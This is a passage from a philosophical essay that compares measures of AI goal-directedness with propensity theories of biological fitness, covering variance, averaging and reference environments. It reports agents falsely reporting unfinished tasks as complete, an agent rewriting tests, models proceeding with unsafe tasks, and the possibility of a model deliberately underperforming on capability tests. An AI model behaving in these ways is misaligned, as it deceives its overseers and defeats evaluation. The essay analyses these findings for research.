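MEG avoids this conclusion because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese and so scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. This objection is weak if the score measures evidence, since nothing a mouse does in that maze could show that it is good at getting cheese. But a hungry mouse that searches every corner also scores 0, although it is plainly looking for food. Scheffler raised the same problem with his example of a cat at an empty mousehole. Finding out what the mouse is after requires testing it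 with cheese in the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard's stone scores 0 for the same reason. They are less sure about their black hole, because the mouse does choose which way to turn. But MEG correctly scores this case 0 too, without relying on the theorem about outcomes a system can't affect. If both moves lead to the black hole, only one level of success is possible, and the most random policy that achieves it is to toss a coin, so the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than guessing. The score could be higher if we counted falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, so the remaining problem is how finely to describe the goal.

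MEG doesn't solve that problem, as one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments illustrates. In a small grid, a system has to reach a goal at the far end of a cliff while a wind blows it towards the edge. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The MEG score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, even though the policy was always the best possible. When they searched for the utility function that best fitted the system's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

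MEG therefore tends to give a higher score to a narrow goal than to a broad one. If a mouse is happy with any cheese but always takes the nearest piece, "the nearest piece" will score higher than "any piece". To tell the two goals apart, we could remove the nearest piece and see whether the mouse goes to another.

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, two mice compete for the same cheese. When one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other makes decisions, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed probabilities, which is a reasonable assumption for a mouse alone in a maze but not for AI agents that bargain with each other.

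### How much of its ability a system uses

The mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may not care much about cheese, or it may have a cold. MEG would give it the same score in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as a fraction:

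GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Stacking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and a model has the skills to reach 17 cm but reaches 16.5 cm. It achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random stacking, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A clumsier model that has the skills to reach only 16 cm, and does so, scores 1 despite building a shorter tower. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability.

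Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically 10 per cent. The researchers set four main tasks and tested the skills for each one separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
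| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure, choose and build | All of these |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, one action in five went wrong at random, and one message in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

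To estimate how well the model would do on Information Gathering if it used its full ability, the researchers first asked it only to measure the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which took the true heights of a set of blocks, added errors drawn from that record, and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The average true height of those pairs is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the main task as it did in the separate test.

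Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. Its output included a note that it should probably measure again, but it built the tower without doing so, and the result was poor.

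A model's goal-directedness could differ from its performance. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still showed very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

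The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers counted how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable disposition of a model, though all the tests involved blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a system prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when the prompt said its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its skills allowed.

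Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could deal with the stone and the black hole. But in both cases, using full ability achieves no more than behaving at random, so the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The approach is more useful for a mouse with a cold, because we could test its poor sense of smell separately and allow for it.

### A possible circle

Everitt and colleagues have to know what a model is capable of before they can say how hard it is trying. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a model as capable of something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. If trying just means using your capabilities, each definition depends on the other, and we could never tell whether a model that builds poor towers lacks skill or isn't trying hard.

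Harding and Sharadin avoid the circle by saying that a model is trying to add if that is the best explanation of its output. They include trying in their definition of capability because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model's answer of 57 is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

They suggest a test for whether a model is trying to add. If we change 23 to 24 in an addition problem, the answer should change, and if we write "plus" instead of "+", it should stay the same. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and checks whether the rest are reliably correct. The test doesn't require any knowledge of the model's ability. A model whose answers are always one too high would pass, even though it can't add.

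"Trying" has a different meaning in each paper. Harding and Sharadin test which task the model is attempting, while Everitt and colleagues measure how much effort it puts in. When Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, it was attempting the right task, so its mistakes would count against its ability under Harding and Sharadin's test, but Everitt and colleagues count them against its goal-directedness.

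The definitions therefore aren't circular, but they are hard to apply in practice, because we can measure a model's ability only when it makes a full effort, and we need to know its ability to recognise a full effort. Harding and Sharadin's definition helps a little. It requires success under some set of conditions, so an evaluator can try many prompts and take the best result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

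Separate tests of sub-skills also give only a minimum estimate of a model's ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this, since models did worse in the larger tasks and the length of the text they had to process didn't explain it. This is good evidence that models try harder in the small tasks, but not that they try their hardest. A model that always measured once would look unskilled and get a score of 1, even if it could easily have measured ten times. So would a model that deliberately did badly in both the skill tests and the main task. The sub-skill tests show a model's full ability only if it makes a full effort in them. Otherwise, the score shows only whether the model tries less hard in big tasks than in small ones.

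The score can also be too low if combining skills is itself a skill. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that open-source models generally struggled to recognise and combine skills they had seen in simple examples. *EVM-QuestBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for blockchain transactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did reasonably well on single actions but passed only 13 of 45 tasks that combined several, while the best models passed between 33 and 41. The paper concludes that Haiku lacked a capability, whereas the same gap would count as a lack of goal-directedness under Everitt and colleagues' formula.

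Everitt and colleagues checked for this problem. They read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right overall approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. An inability to plan is also a less likely explanation when a newer model builds a poor tower from five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 difficult planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best specialised program.

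Biologists who estimate fitness from separate measurements of survival and fertility face only half of this difficulty. Their estimate may be wrong if survival and fertility interact, but they don't have to consider whether a moth was doing its best when they measured its fertility.

Harding and Sharadin's definition has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. The model might still be such that it would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it is able to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that an action leading to the result be practically available to the model, which they interpret as the model having some real probability of taking that action. Ability then depends partly on what a model is likely to do, so it is not entirely separate from the model's tendencies.

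### Measures from 2026

Developers have since replaced the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested. The newer studies test more recent models but mostly measure things related to goal-directedness, such as effort, persistence and consistency.

*No Reset* (2026) gave agents a series of tasks without clearing their memory between tasks. Every leading model produced 20 to 60 per cent less output per task than when it did each task in isolation. On one benchmark, the drop began with the second task, long before the agents ran short of memory space. Some of the saving came from efficiency, because agents wrote small programs and reused them later. But DeepSeek v4 Pro, which cut its output by 60 per cent, also made broad, careless edits to code and rewrote existing tests ten times as often. We therefore can't tell from a drop in effort whether a model has become less goal-directed unless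 we also know what it could have achieved.

Stopping early is just as ambiguous, because an agent may be lazy or may not know how to go on. The agents in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which had to sort out problems for patients, usually started the work but stopped before finishing, and they often reported that it was complete. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a correct sequence of steps, its success rate rose from 30 to 92 per cent, so it had failed mainly because it didn't know what to do next.

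Two studies of the small model gpt-oss-20b try to distinguish mistakes caused by ignorance from those caused by a lack of goal-directedness, by estimating what the model believes from its internal states. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58 per cent of its wrong moves in a maze would have been right if the maze had been as the model seemed to represent it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each position, and calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given its beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model had reasoned about its move. These loss figures are rough, because the inferred values correctly predicted only 45 per cent of moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

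Persistence is easier to observe, but more of it isn't always better. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models could abandon a goal when a better one came along. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, at most once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate a finite score for its persistence. GPT-5 was more persistent than people but completed slightly fewer goals, averaging 36.7 against their 38.6. Judged by persistence alone, both models would rank above humans.

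*Just Do It!?* (2025) measured the opposite fault to slacking, which it calls blind goal-directedness. It gave agents computer tasks that they should have questioned or refused, such as unsafe or impossible ones. On average, models showed an intention to go ahead anyway in 81 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63 per cent. The study scored intention and completion separately, which matters because some small models seemed safe when they were merely too incompetent to finish.

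*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether models' mistakes are directed towards any goal. It divides errors into a systematic part, which is the same from run to run, and an inconsistent part, which varies. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors became, and more capable models weren't reliably more consistent. The paper concludes that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks probably won't correspond to any stable goal. If so, a predictive measure like MEG should give little evidence of a hidden goal in those failures, though it could still give strong evidence of a goal in the same model's successes.

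## Is the expected outcome the right measure of a disposition?

MEG is an average over the things a system might do. Mills and Beatty likewise defined an organism's fitness as an average, its expected number of offspring. Averages leave out how widely outcomes vary and whether they vary together, and in the 1980s philosophers of biology realised that both can affect which organisms take over a population. Two types can have the same expected number of offspring even though one is almost certain to replace the other in the long run.

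### Separate luck and shared luck

The philosophers had been reading the biologist John Gillespie, who wrote several papers in the 1970s about variance in the number of offspring. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. If an organism is equally likely to leave one offspring or three, its mean is 2, each outcome is 1 away from the mean, and its variance is 1.

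Suppose a population contains a thousand such organisms. If each has its own luck, good and bad luck will mostly cancel out, and the next generation will almost certainly number between 1,900 and 2,100. If the weather determines how many offspring they all have, the next generation will number either 1,000 or 3,000. Biologists call the variance within-generation when individuals have separate luck, and between-generation when a whole generation shares it. Each organism has the same probabilities in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by studying one organism's chances.

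Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, recounts Gillespie's example of separate luck. A bird's nest has about a one in ten chance of escaping predators. If the bird lays ten eggs in one nest, it has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no offspring and a 10 per cent chance of leaving ten. If it lays five eggs in each of two nests, it has an 81 per cent chance of leaving none, an 18 per cent chance of leaving five and a 1 per cent chance of leaving ten. The expected number is one either way, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two. Gillespie showed that selection favours the lower variance, and gave an approximate formula for a population of N individuals:

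fitness ≈ mean − (variance ÷ N)

Among 100 birds, this gives 0.91 for one nest and 0.955 for two. Among 10,000 birds, it gives 0.9991 and 0.99955, so the second nest's advantage almost disappears.

Sober uses four cows to show why spread makes a difference. Two steady cows always have two calves each, while two variable cows each independently have one or three with equal probability. The steady pair therefore has four calves in total, and the variable pair has two, four or six, with an average of four. But the steady pair's share of all the calves is then 67, 50 or 40 per cent, and the average weighted by probability is 52 per cent. It is above half because two extra calves raise the variable pair's share by 10 percentage points, while two fewer lower it by 17.

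When a whole generation shares its luck, Gillespie's correction is different:

fitness ≈ mean − (variance ÷ 2)

Population size no longer appears, because having more organisms doesn't help if they all have a bad year together.

### Why shared luck slows growth

Philosophers usually illustrate shared luck by comparing two types of organism that each start with one individual. Members of the steady type always leave two offspring. Members of the variable type all leave one offspring in a bad generation and three in a good one, and good and bad generations are equally likely. After ten generations, the steady type has 1,024 members. The variable type triples in each good generation and stays the same size in each bad one, so after five of each it has 3⁵, or 243.

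The variable type's expected size is still 1,024, the same as the steady type's, because a few very lucky histories raise the average. In one history out of 1,024, all ten generations are good and the variable type reaches 59,049. It overtakes the steady type only if at least seven generations are good. Such histories have a combined probability of 17 per cent but contribute more than three quarters of the variable type's expected size.

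The typical result is predicted by the geometric mean, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. For 1 and 3 it is the square root of 3, about 1.73, and ten generations of growth at that rate give 243. *On geometric mean fitness* explains why this works. Each generation multiplies the population by some number, so it adds the logarithm of that number to the logarithm of the population's size. Over many generations, the average of the added logarithms approaches its expected value, just as the frequency of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. Long-run growth therefore depends on the expected logarithm, and the geometric mean is that logarithm converted back into a number of offspring.

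Gillespie's formula for shared luck only approximates the geometric mean. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, states it with the condition that the average number of offspring is close to one. For a type that leaves 0.9 offspring per head in bad years and 1.1 in good ones, the formula and the geometric mean both give 0.995. For the type that leaves one or three offspring, the formula gives 2 − ½, or 1.5, well below the geometric mean of 1.73. Over ten generations, the formula would predict 58-fold growth instead of 243-fold.

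A high expected number doesn't guarantee survival. Sober describes an example that Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen published in 1969, in which a population grows by 10 per cent in nine years out of ten, on average, and loses 70 per cent of its members in the other. Its expected size rises by 2 per cent a year, but its geometric mean growth factor is only about 0.97, so it is virtually certain to die out. Among a large number of such populations, nearly all would disappear within a thousand years and a few would become enormous.

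Most real populations lie somewhere between wholly separate and wholly shared luck. Schreiber combines Gillespie's two formulas by adding a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when individuals' luck is independent and 1 when they all do equally well or badly:

long-term fitness = mean − (ρ × variance ÷ 2) − ((1 − ρ) × variance ÷ N)

Schreiber applies this to two types of organism, one that specialises in wet conditions and one that hedges by having a quarter of its members specialise in dry conditions instead. The wet specialist has a slightly higher average number of offspring (0.8 against 0.794, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result), but the hedging type suffers less in a dry year. Selection favours the specialist if each individual meets its own conditions, and the hedgers if everyone shares the same weather. In a population of 500, the advantage switches to the hedgers when the correlation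 in conditions reaches about 0.4. Neither type's average changes, so we can't tell from the expected number of offspring which type will win.

### Repairs to the definition

Beatty and Finsen relied on results like these when they turned against the original definition in 1989. They added that skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution, can matter as well as variance. They illustrated their doubts about the time horizon with a trait that at first leaves more offspring than its rival but later falls behind and eventually leaves none.

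Brandon responded in 1990 by subtracting a correction from the expected number of offspring. He described the correction only as "some function" of the variance and of the pattern of variation, so biologists would have to work out a different function for each kind of population. The correction protects the definition from Gillespie's examples, but Brandon didn't specify how much fitness an organism loses for a given amount of variance.

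Sober traced the problem to what biologists want fitness to predict. If they want the expected number of individuals with a trait, the arithmetic mean is all they need, as the expected total of 1,024 illustrates. But they usually want to know how common the trait will be relative to others, and we can't calculate a trait's expected share of a population by dividing its expected number by the expected total. In the example of the four cows, the expected number of calves is four for each pair, but the steady pair's expected share of the herd is 52 per cent. Sober therefore accepted the corrections, although he thought the one containing population size was hard to reconcile with the idea that fitness is an organism's own propensity.

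Sober worried less about which time span to use. One baby may be more likely than another to reach 20 but less likely to reach 60, and we don't have to decide which is "really" more likely to survive, as long as we say which age we mean. But even a short-term measure sometimes has to extend beyond one generation. A mother with five sons and five daughters has as many offspring as a mother with ten daughters, but if one sex is scarce in the population, they can expect different numbers of grandchildren.

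In 2013 Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, tried to deal with all these problems at once. They distinguished the propensity itself from any number that summarises it. On their account, the propensity covers every line of descendants that an organism might found, together with the probability of each. The counterexamples show that the expected number of offspring is a poor summary, and leave open whether fitness is a propensity. Pence and Ramsey proposed this summary instead:

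F = exp(the limit, as t grows, of (1 ÷ t) × the average of ln(number of descendants at time t))

We take the logarithm of the number of descendants in each possible future, average these logarithms by probability, divide by the time elapsed, and find the value the result approaches as time increases. We then undo the logarithm. The steady type scores 2, and the type that leaves one or three offspring scores 1.73. The formula also handles a mutation in fruit flies that doesn't affect how many offspring a fly has but makes all of them sterile. A fly with this mutation is as fit as any other if fitness is the expected number of offspring, although it will have no grandchildren. And because the formula divides by time rather than by the number of generations, an organism that has its two offspring early in life scores higher than one that has them late.

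Extinction is a problem for the formula. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula, taken literally, gives a score of zero to any organism with some chance of leaving no descendants. The wildebeest with a 0.3 probability of leaving no calves would score zero, and so would a much healthier animal. Pence and Ramsey rely on an assumption about survival that they admit is biologically unrealistic, and suggest counting a lineage as extinct once it falls below some small size. They also assume that crowding doesn't affect selection and that the population doesn't fluctuate chaotically, though they point to more advanced mathematics for those cases. In *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Mayne reports doubts about whether real populations regularly meet such conditions.

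Biologists also don't always want to know about the infinite long run. *On geometric mean fitness* mentions coral reef fish that compete for a small number of sites. When the population is small, the probability that a rare variant will eventually take over predicts its success better than the geometric mean does. In another example, the type with the higher long-run growth rate is bound to win in the end, but for a long time it has a significant chance of being very rare. The paper concludes that no measure of fitness is correct for every purpose, because the right one depends on the question and on the model of the population.

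Mayne reaches a similar position but keeps the propensity view. On this account, biologists may use different formulas in different cases to connect the success of individuals with the success of traits. This seems the most defensible response, provided that biologists choose the measure before they see the result. Researchers can avoid trivial goals in the same way, by naming the goal first.

### Does variance matter after all?

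In 2013, Grant Ramsey and Pence wrote that fitness is sensitive to variance. Ramsey has since argued, in *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, that neither variance nor population size affects fitness, and that philosophers have spent decades repairing a definition because of a mathematical mistake.

Ramsey argues that to isolate the effect of variance, we have to compare types with the same average, and that it has to be the right kind of average. If a type that leaves none or one offspring grows more slowly than a type that always leaves two, nobody would blame its variance, since its average is lower. When a whole generation shares its luck, the population grows by multiplication, so he thinks we should hold the geometric mean constant. "Always two" should then be compared with "one or four", whose geometric mean is also 2. After five good generations and five bad ones, "one or four" has 4⁵ = 1,024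 members, the same as "always two". The usual comparison with "one or three" was bound to favour the steady type, because (2 + 1) × (2 − 1) is less than 2 × 2.

The arithmetic is right, but it implies that the expected number of offspring was the wrong measure when luck is shared. Ramsey himself says that the steady type is fitter than the type that leaves one or three, although the expected number is two for both. The type that leaves one or four has to average 2.5 offspring to match the steady type's 2, and the extra half compensates for its variance.

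The same mathematics applies to rectangles. A rectangle with sides of 1 and 3 has the same perimeter as a square with sides of 2 but a smaller area. A rectangle with sides of 1 and 4 has the same area as the square, but only because its longer perimeter makes up for its shape, so shape still affects area. In the same way, whether variance "matters" depends on which average we hold constant. Both sides agree about how many descendants each type will typically have.

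Ramsey does have a good point about Brandon's and Gillespie's corrections. The geometric mean isn't really a mean with some variance subtracted. A type that leaves 1.5 offspring per head in four years out of five, and four in the fifth, has the same mean and variance as the type that leaves one or three, but its geometric mean is about 1.83 instead of 1.73. Variance is therefore only a rough guide to how spread affects growth.

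For separate luck, however, he keeps the original definition and argues that Gillespie's correction concerns a type's share of the population, not its growth. Suppose someone adds one penny and one dime every day to a jar that contains mostly pennies. The dimes become a larger share of the coins, although dimes and pennies increase by the same number. Similarly, the gambling cows have the same expected number of calves as the steady cows, but a smaller expected share of the herd.

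This reply works if the herd can grow freely, but Gillespie was describing a population of fixed size, where a smaller share means fewer individuals. If the pasture can support only four cows in the next generation, and the calves are culled at random to that number, the steady pair can expect 2.07 surviving calves and the gamblers 1.93. Ramsey could count the calves before the cull, when the expected numbers are still equal. However, the propensity view defines fitness as a disposition to survive and reproduce, so it seems the calves' chances of surviving the cull should count too.

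### Two agents with the same average

Researchers face the same choice when they summarise what an AI agent tends to do. Suppose two agents attempt a task of ten steps. Agent A gets each step right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Agent B gets every step right in 90 per cent of its runs and every step wrong in the rest, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the instructions. Both agents get nine steps right on average. If the task requires all ten steps to be right, A completes it in about 35 per cent of runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and B in 90 per cent.

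B does better here although its results vary much more. In the biological examples, greater spread and closer correlation between individuals were both disadvantages. But an agent that must get everything right does better if its mistakes fall in the same run, because ten mistakes then spoil one run instead of as many as ten. If the task allows some mistakes, spreading them out can be better.

| What counts as success | Agent A | Agent B |
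|---|---|---|
| All ten steps right | 35% | 90% |
| At least nine right | 74% | 90% |
| At least eight right | 93% | 90% |
| At least one right | Almost 100% | 90% |

So whether a goal-directed system should have a low or a high spread depends on the goal. If the agents are copying ten files and each file is useful by itself, they are equally good. If they are typing a ten-digit code, B is far better. If they are knocking on ten doors to find one person who will help, A is almost certain to succeed and B fails one time in ten.

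The measures that researchers have proposed for AI systems also depend on this choice. Suppose each step offers two options, one of them right. A and B both have a MEG score of 3.7 nats for the goal of getting as many steps right as possible, but for the goal of finishing the whole task, A scores 1.8 and B scores 5.9. Everitt and colleagues' fraction changes in the same way. If both agents have the skill to do every step perfectly, each scores 0.8 when performance means the number of correct steps, but A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.9 when performance means finishing. A researcher who reports that an agent is "80 per cent goal-directed" therefore also needs to say how performance was defined, because a different definition could more than halve the figure.

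### What a definition has to specify

Biologists can appeal to population growth to decide which average to use. Growth rates multiply across generations, so if good and bad years affect everyone alike and the population is large, the geometric mean predicts long-run growth and the arithmetic mean doesn't. We have no similar basis for choosing how to average an AI agent's results. The choice depends partly on what we want to predict and partly on the goal. If the goal is to enter a ten-digit code, for example, getting nine digits right is no better than getting none right.

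Anyone who defines goal-directedness by a system's average success has to say what they are averaging, such as correct steps, finished tasks or some measure of value, and how variation in success counts. If one system always gets halfway to its charger and another reaches it half the time but otherwise never moves, they make the same average progress. But only the second ever reaches the charger, and it would be odd for a definition to treat them as equally directed at getting there.

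As with the thousand organisms, we can't find correlation by studying one case at a time. Someone who tested A and B on single steps would get 90 per cent for both and have no reason to suspect that they differ. Correlation can also hold between runs. Suppose a thousand copies of Agent B work at the same time. If each copy misreads its instructions independently, about 900 will finish. If they all receive the same instructions and read them the same way, either all of them will finish or none will. The average is 900 in both cases, but in the second we can't rely on some copies to do the job when others fail.

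The time horizon can also reverse a ranking. An Agent C that gets each step right with an independent probability of 0.98 would finish a five-step task 90.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than B, which finishes 90 per cent of the time. On ten steps C falls to 82 per cent, and on fifty to 36, while B stays at 90 if its failures still come all at once. As with the two babies, neither agent is simply more reliable than the other. A researcher can't infer whether an agent will carry a goal through a week's work from its average success in a five-minute test, even if both involve the same kind of step.

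## Which environments should count?

Agents A, B and C faced the same kind of step every time, but most systems do better in some settings than in others. Suppose a specialist system reaches a certain outcome in 95 per cent of familiar settings and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If we give familiar settings a weight of 0.9, its average success rate is (0.9 × 95) + (0.1 × 20), or 87.5 per cent. If we give them a weight of 0.5, the average is 57.5 per cent, although the system has not changed. An all-rounder that succeeds in 70 per cent of settings of either kind scores lower than the specialist on the first weighting and higher on the second. The two score equally when familiar settings have a weight of two thirds.

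Fitness, like goal-directedness, has to be defined relative to a reference environment, which is a range of circumstances with weights attached. Biologists can't say how fit an organism is without specifying this environment, and it is surprisingly hard to specify in general terms.

### Too narrow an environment

Abrams (2007), in *Fitness and Propensity's Annulment?*, argues that the propensity view fails if an organism's environment is simply its actual surroundings. A die has a one in six chance of landing on four if we describe the event only as a toss. If we add the die's exact height, spin and starting position, the chance moves close to 0 or 1, because large objects behave almost deterministically. Details matter in the same way for an insect, since a small shift in the wind can carry its scent to another animal, or hide the insect behind a leaf as a predator flies past. Once we specify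 every such detail, the insect is almost certain to have the number of offspring it actually has. Its expected number of offspring is then just its actual number, and the tautology problem returns.

Abrams therefore separates the probability of leaving so many offspring in given circumstances from the probability of meeting those circumstances in the first place. If the former is nearly always 0 or 1, all the chance in fitness has to come from the latter. Even if it isn't, fitness depends on both:

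expected offspring = the sum, over all circumstances, of (probability of meeting them × expected offspring in them)

In one of Abrams's examples, 60 per cent of the trees in a wood are dark and 40 per cent are light, and birds eat the moths they can see. Suppose that a moth's expected number of offspring is five among trees of its own colour and two among the others. A dark moth's overall expected number is then (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 2), or 3.8, and a light moth's is 3.2. Dark moths are therefore fitter, even when they are sitting on light trees. If half the trees were light, the expected number would be 3.5 for both types.

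The trees suggest natural weights in this case, but we still need to know what makes such weights correct in general. We can't just count where the insects were, because dark ones might hatch on light trees for several generations by bad luck, and we would still want to call them fitter. Using the chance that a parent lays its eggs in a given spot doesn't solve the problem, because that chance depends on the parent's own circumstances, which need weights too, and so on back through the generations. Abrams leaves this as a challenge to anyone who defines fitness by objective probabilities.

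### Environments that recur

In *Environmental Grain, Organism Fitness, and Type Fitness*, Abrams (2014) narrows the choice to circumstances that natural selection could respond to. In one example, a sparrow crosses a gap in the trees just as a hawk passes overhead. The hawk injures the sparrow, which escapes into a pond and catches a fatal infection. The sparrow's resistance is low because a landslide diverted the rain, leaving the bird with a poor diet. That exact combination will never happen again, so it can't make one type of sparrow fitter than another. But hawks, injuries, infections and dry spells recur, and they count in proportion to how likely sparrows are to meet them.

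There is no sharp line between the two. A rare condition can still matter if it makes a large difference to fitness or if we study a long enough period. Researchers choose which population and period to study, but Abrams holds that the facts about selection are objective once they have chosen. This seems right, and it means that researchers can measure the weights, for example by counting the dark trees in the wood. The weights are harder to measure for developers of a new AI model, because people may put it to uses that don't exist yet.

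Brandon distinguished three kinds of environment, as Jeler explains in *Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection* (2024). The external environment is everything outside the organism. The ecological environment includes only the factors that affect how many offspring a type can expect, and the selective environment includes only those that affect some types more than others. Jeler imagines two types of plant on a hill with a sunny side and a shaded side. If both types can expect more offspring in the sun, but by the same proportion, the two sides differ ecologically but not selectively. If one type can expect slightly more offspring than the other in the sun and far more in the shade, the two sides are different selective environments.

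Brandon thought that any claim about natural selection should concern a single, uniform selective environment. Millstein (2014), in *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, replies that the boundaries of the population should determine how far the environment extends, whether or not it is uniform. If the plants on both sides of the hill form one population, we should consider the whole hill.

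The weights can also differ from one type to another. In an example from Abrams, type A has a fitness of 10 in a good habitat and 2 in a bad one, while type B has 5 and 1, so A does twice as well in each. But A has only a 10 per cent chance of landing in the good habitat, while B has 90 per cent. A's overall fitness is therefore (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 2), or 2.8, and B's is 4.6. The chances could differ in this way if B's seeds blow further, or if B is an insect that prefers to lay its eggs on the better plant. An AI agent that chooses its own subtasks also influences which settings it encounters, so two agents doing the same job may need different weights.

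### Too wide an environment

A very broad average can be as unhelpful as a very narrow one. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, show this with a game that uses two biased coins. Suppose the red coin lands heads nine times in ten and the blue coin one time in ten. If the players roll a die before every toss to choose the coin, someone who always bets on heads will win about half the tosses in the long run. If they roll the die only once and keep the same coin for the whole game, that player will win about 90 per cent or about 10 per cent of the tosses, depending on the coin, and the average of 50 per cent will describe neither result.

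Similarly, once a factory has permanently darkened a wood, an average that still includes pale trees gives the wrong forecast for the moths. We could avoid this by averaging over a period so long that factories close and the trees recover. But Doulcier and colleagues point out that over such a period, some descendants of dark moths will have mutated into light ones and vice versa. The long-term growth rates of the two lines then converge, so we can no longer use the average to judge which colour is better.

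An AI agent's average success across environments can mislead when the agent moves permanently to one of them. For example, if a company moves an agent from drafting emails to paying bills, its average success over both jobs doesn't predict how well it will pay bills.

### Can a disposition depend on its surroundings?

Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates have the same dispositions whatever their surroundings. Lewis's repair for finks relied on intrinsic properties. McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. For example, a key has the power to open a certain door, and loses that power if someone changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same.

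Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that an account without extrinsic dispositions is simpler, and that we think an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. The second claim is plausible for the fragility of a glass, but much less plausible for the power to open a particular door, since the door would not exist.

The two sides may be describing the same facts differently. The key keeps its disposition to open locks of a certain shape but loses its disposition to open this door. A moth that someone carries out of the wood is still disposed to leave 3.8 offspring in a wood like that one. Suárez (2022), in *The Complex Nexus of Evolutionary Fitness*, makes a related distinction between an organism's propensities, the chances they give rise to in a particular environment, and the frequencies that biologists observe. If we include the environment in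 the description of a disposition, an organism or an AI system can keep that disposition wherever it goes. But it then has a different disposition for every environment, and to get a single measure we still have to choose among them or combine them.

### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock go further and hold that goal-directedness comes largely from the surroundings. *Field goals* summarises their view that a goal-directed thing is immersed in a larger field that guides it. A sunflower's head follows the sun across the sky because it is immersed in the sun's rays, and it would stop moving without them. A field that extends well beyond the thing can guide it from many starting points and bring it back after a disturbance, so the theory offers an explanation of plasticity and persistence.

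McShea and Babcock don't deny that internal mechanisms are necessary. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a dung beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts, and grants that it couldn't do so without its visual system, neural pathways and motor controls. It is disputed whether that concession is enough. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges the theory, describing it as modelling living things on artefacts.

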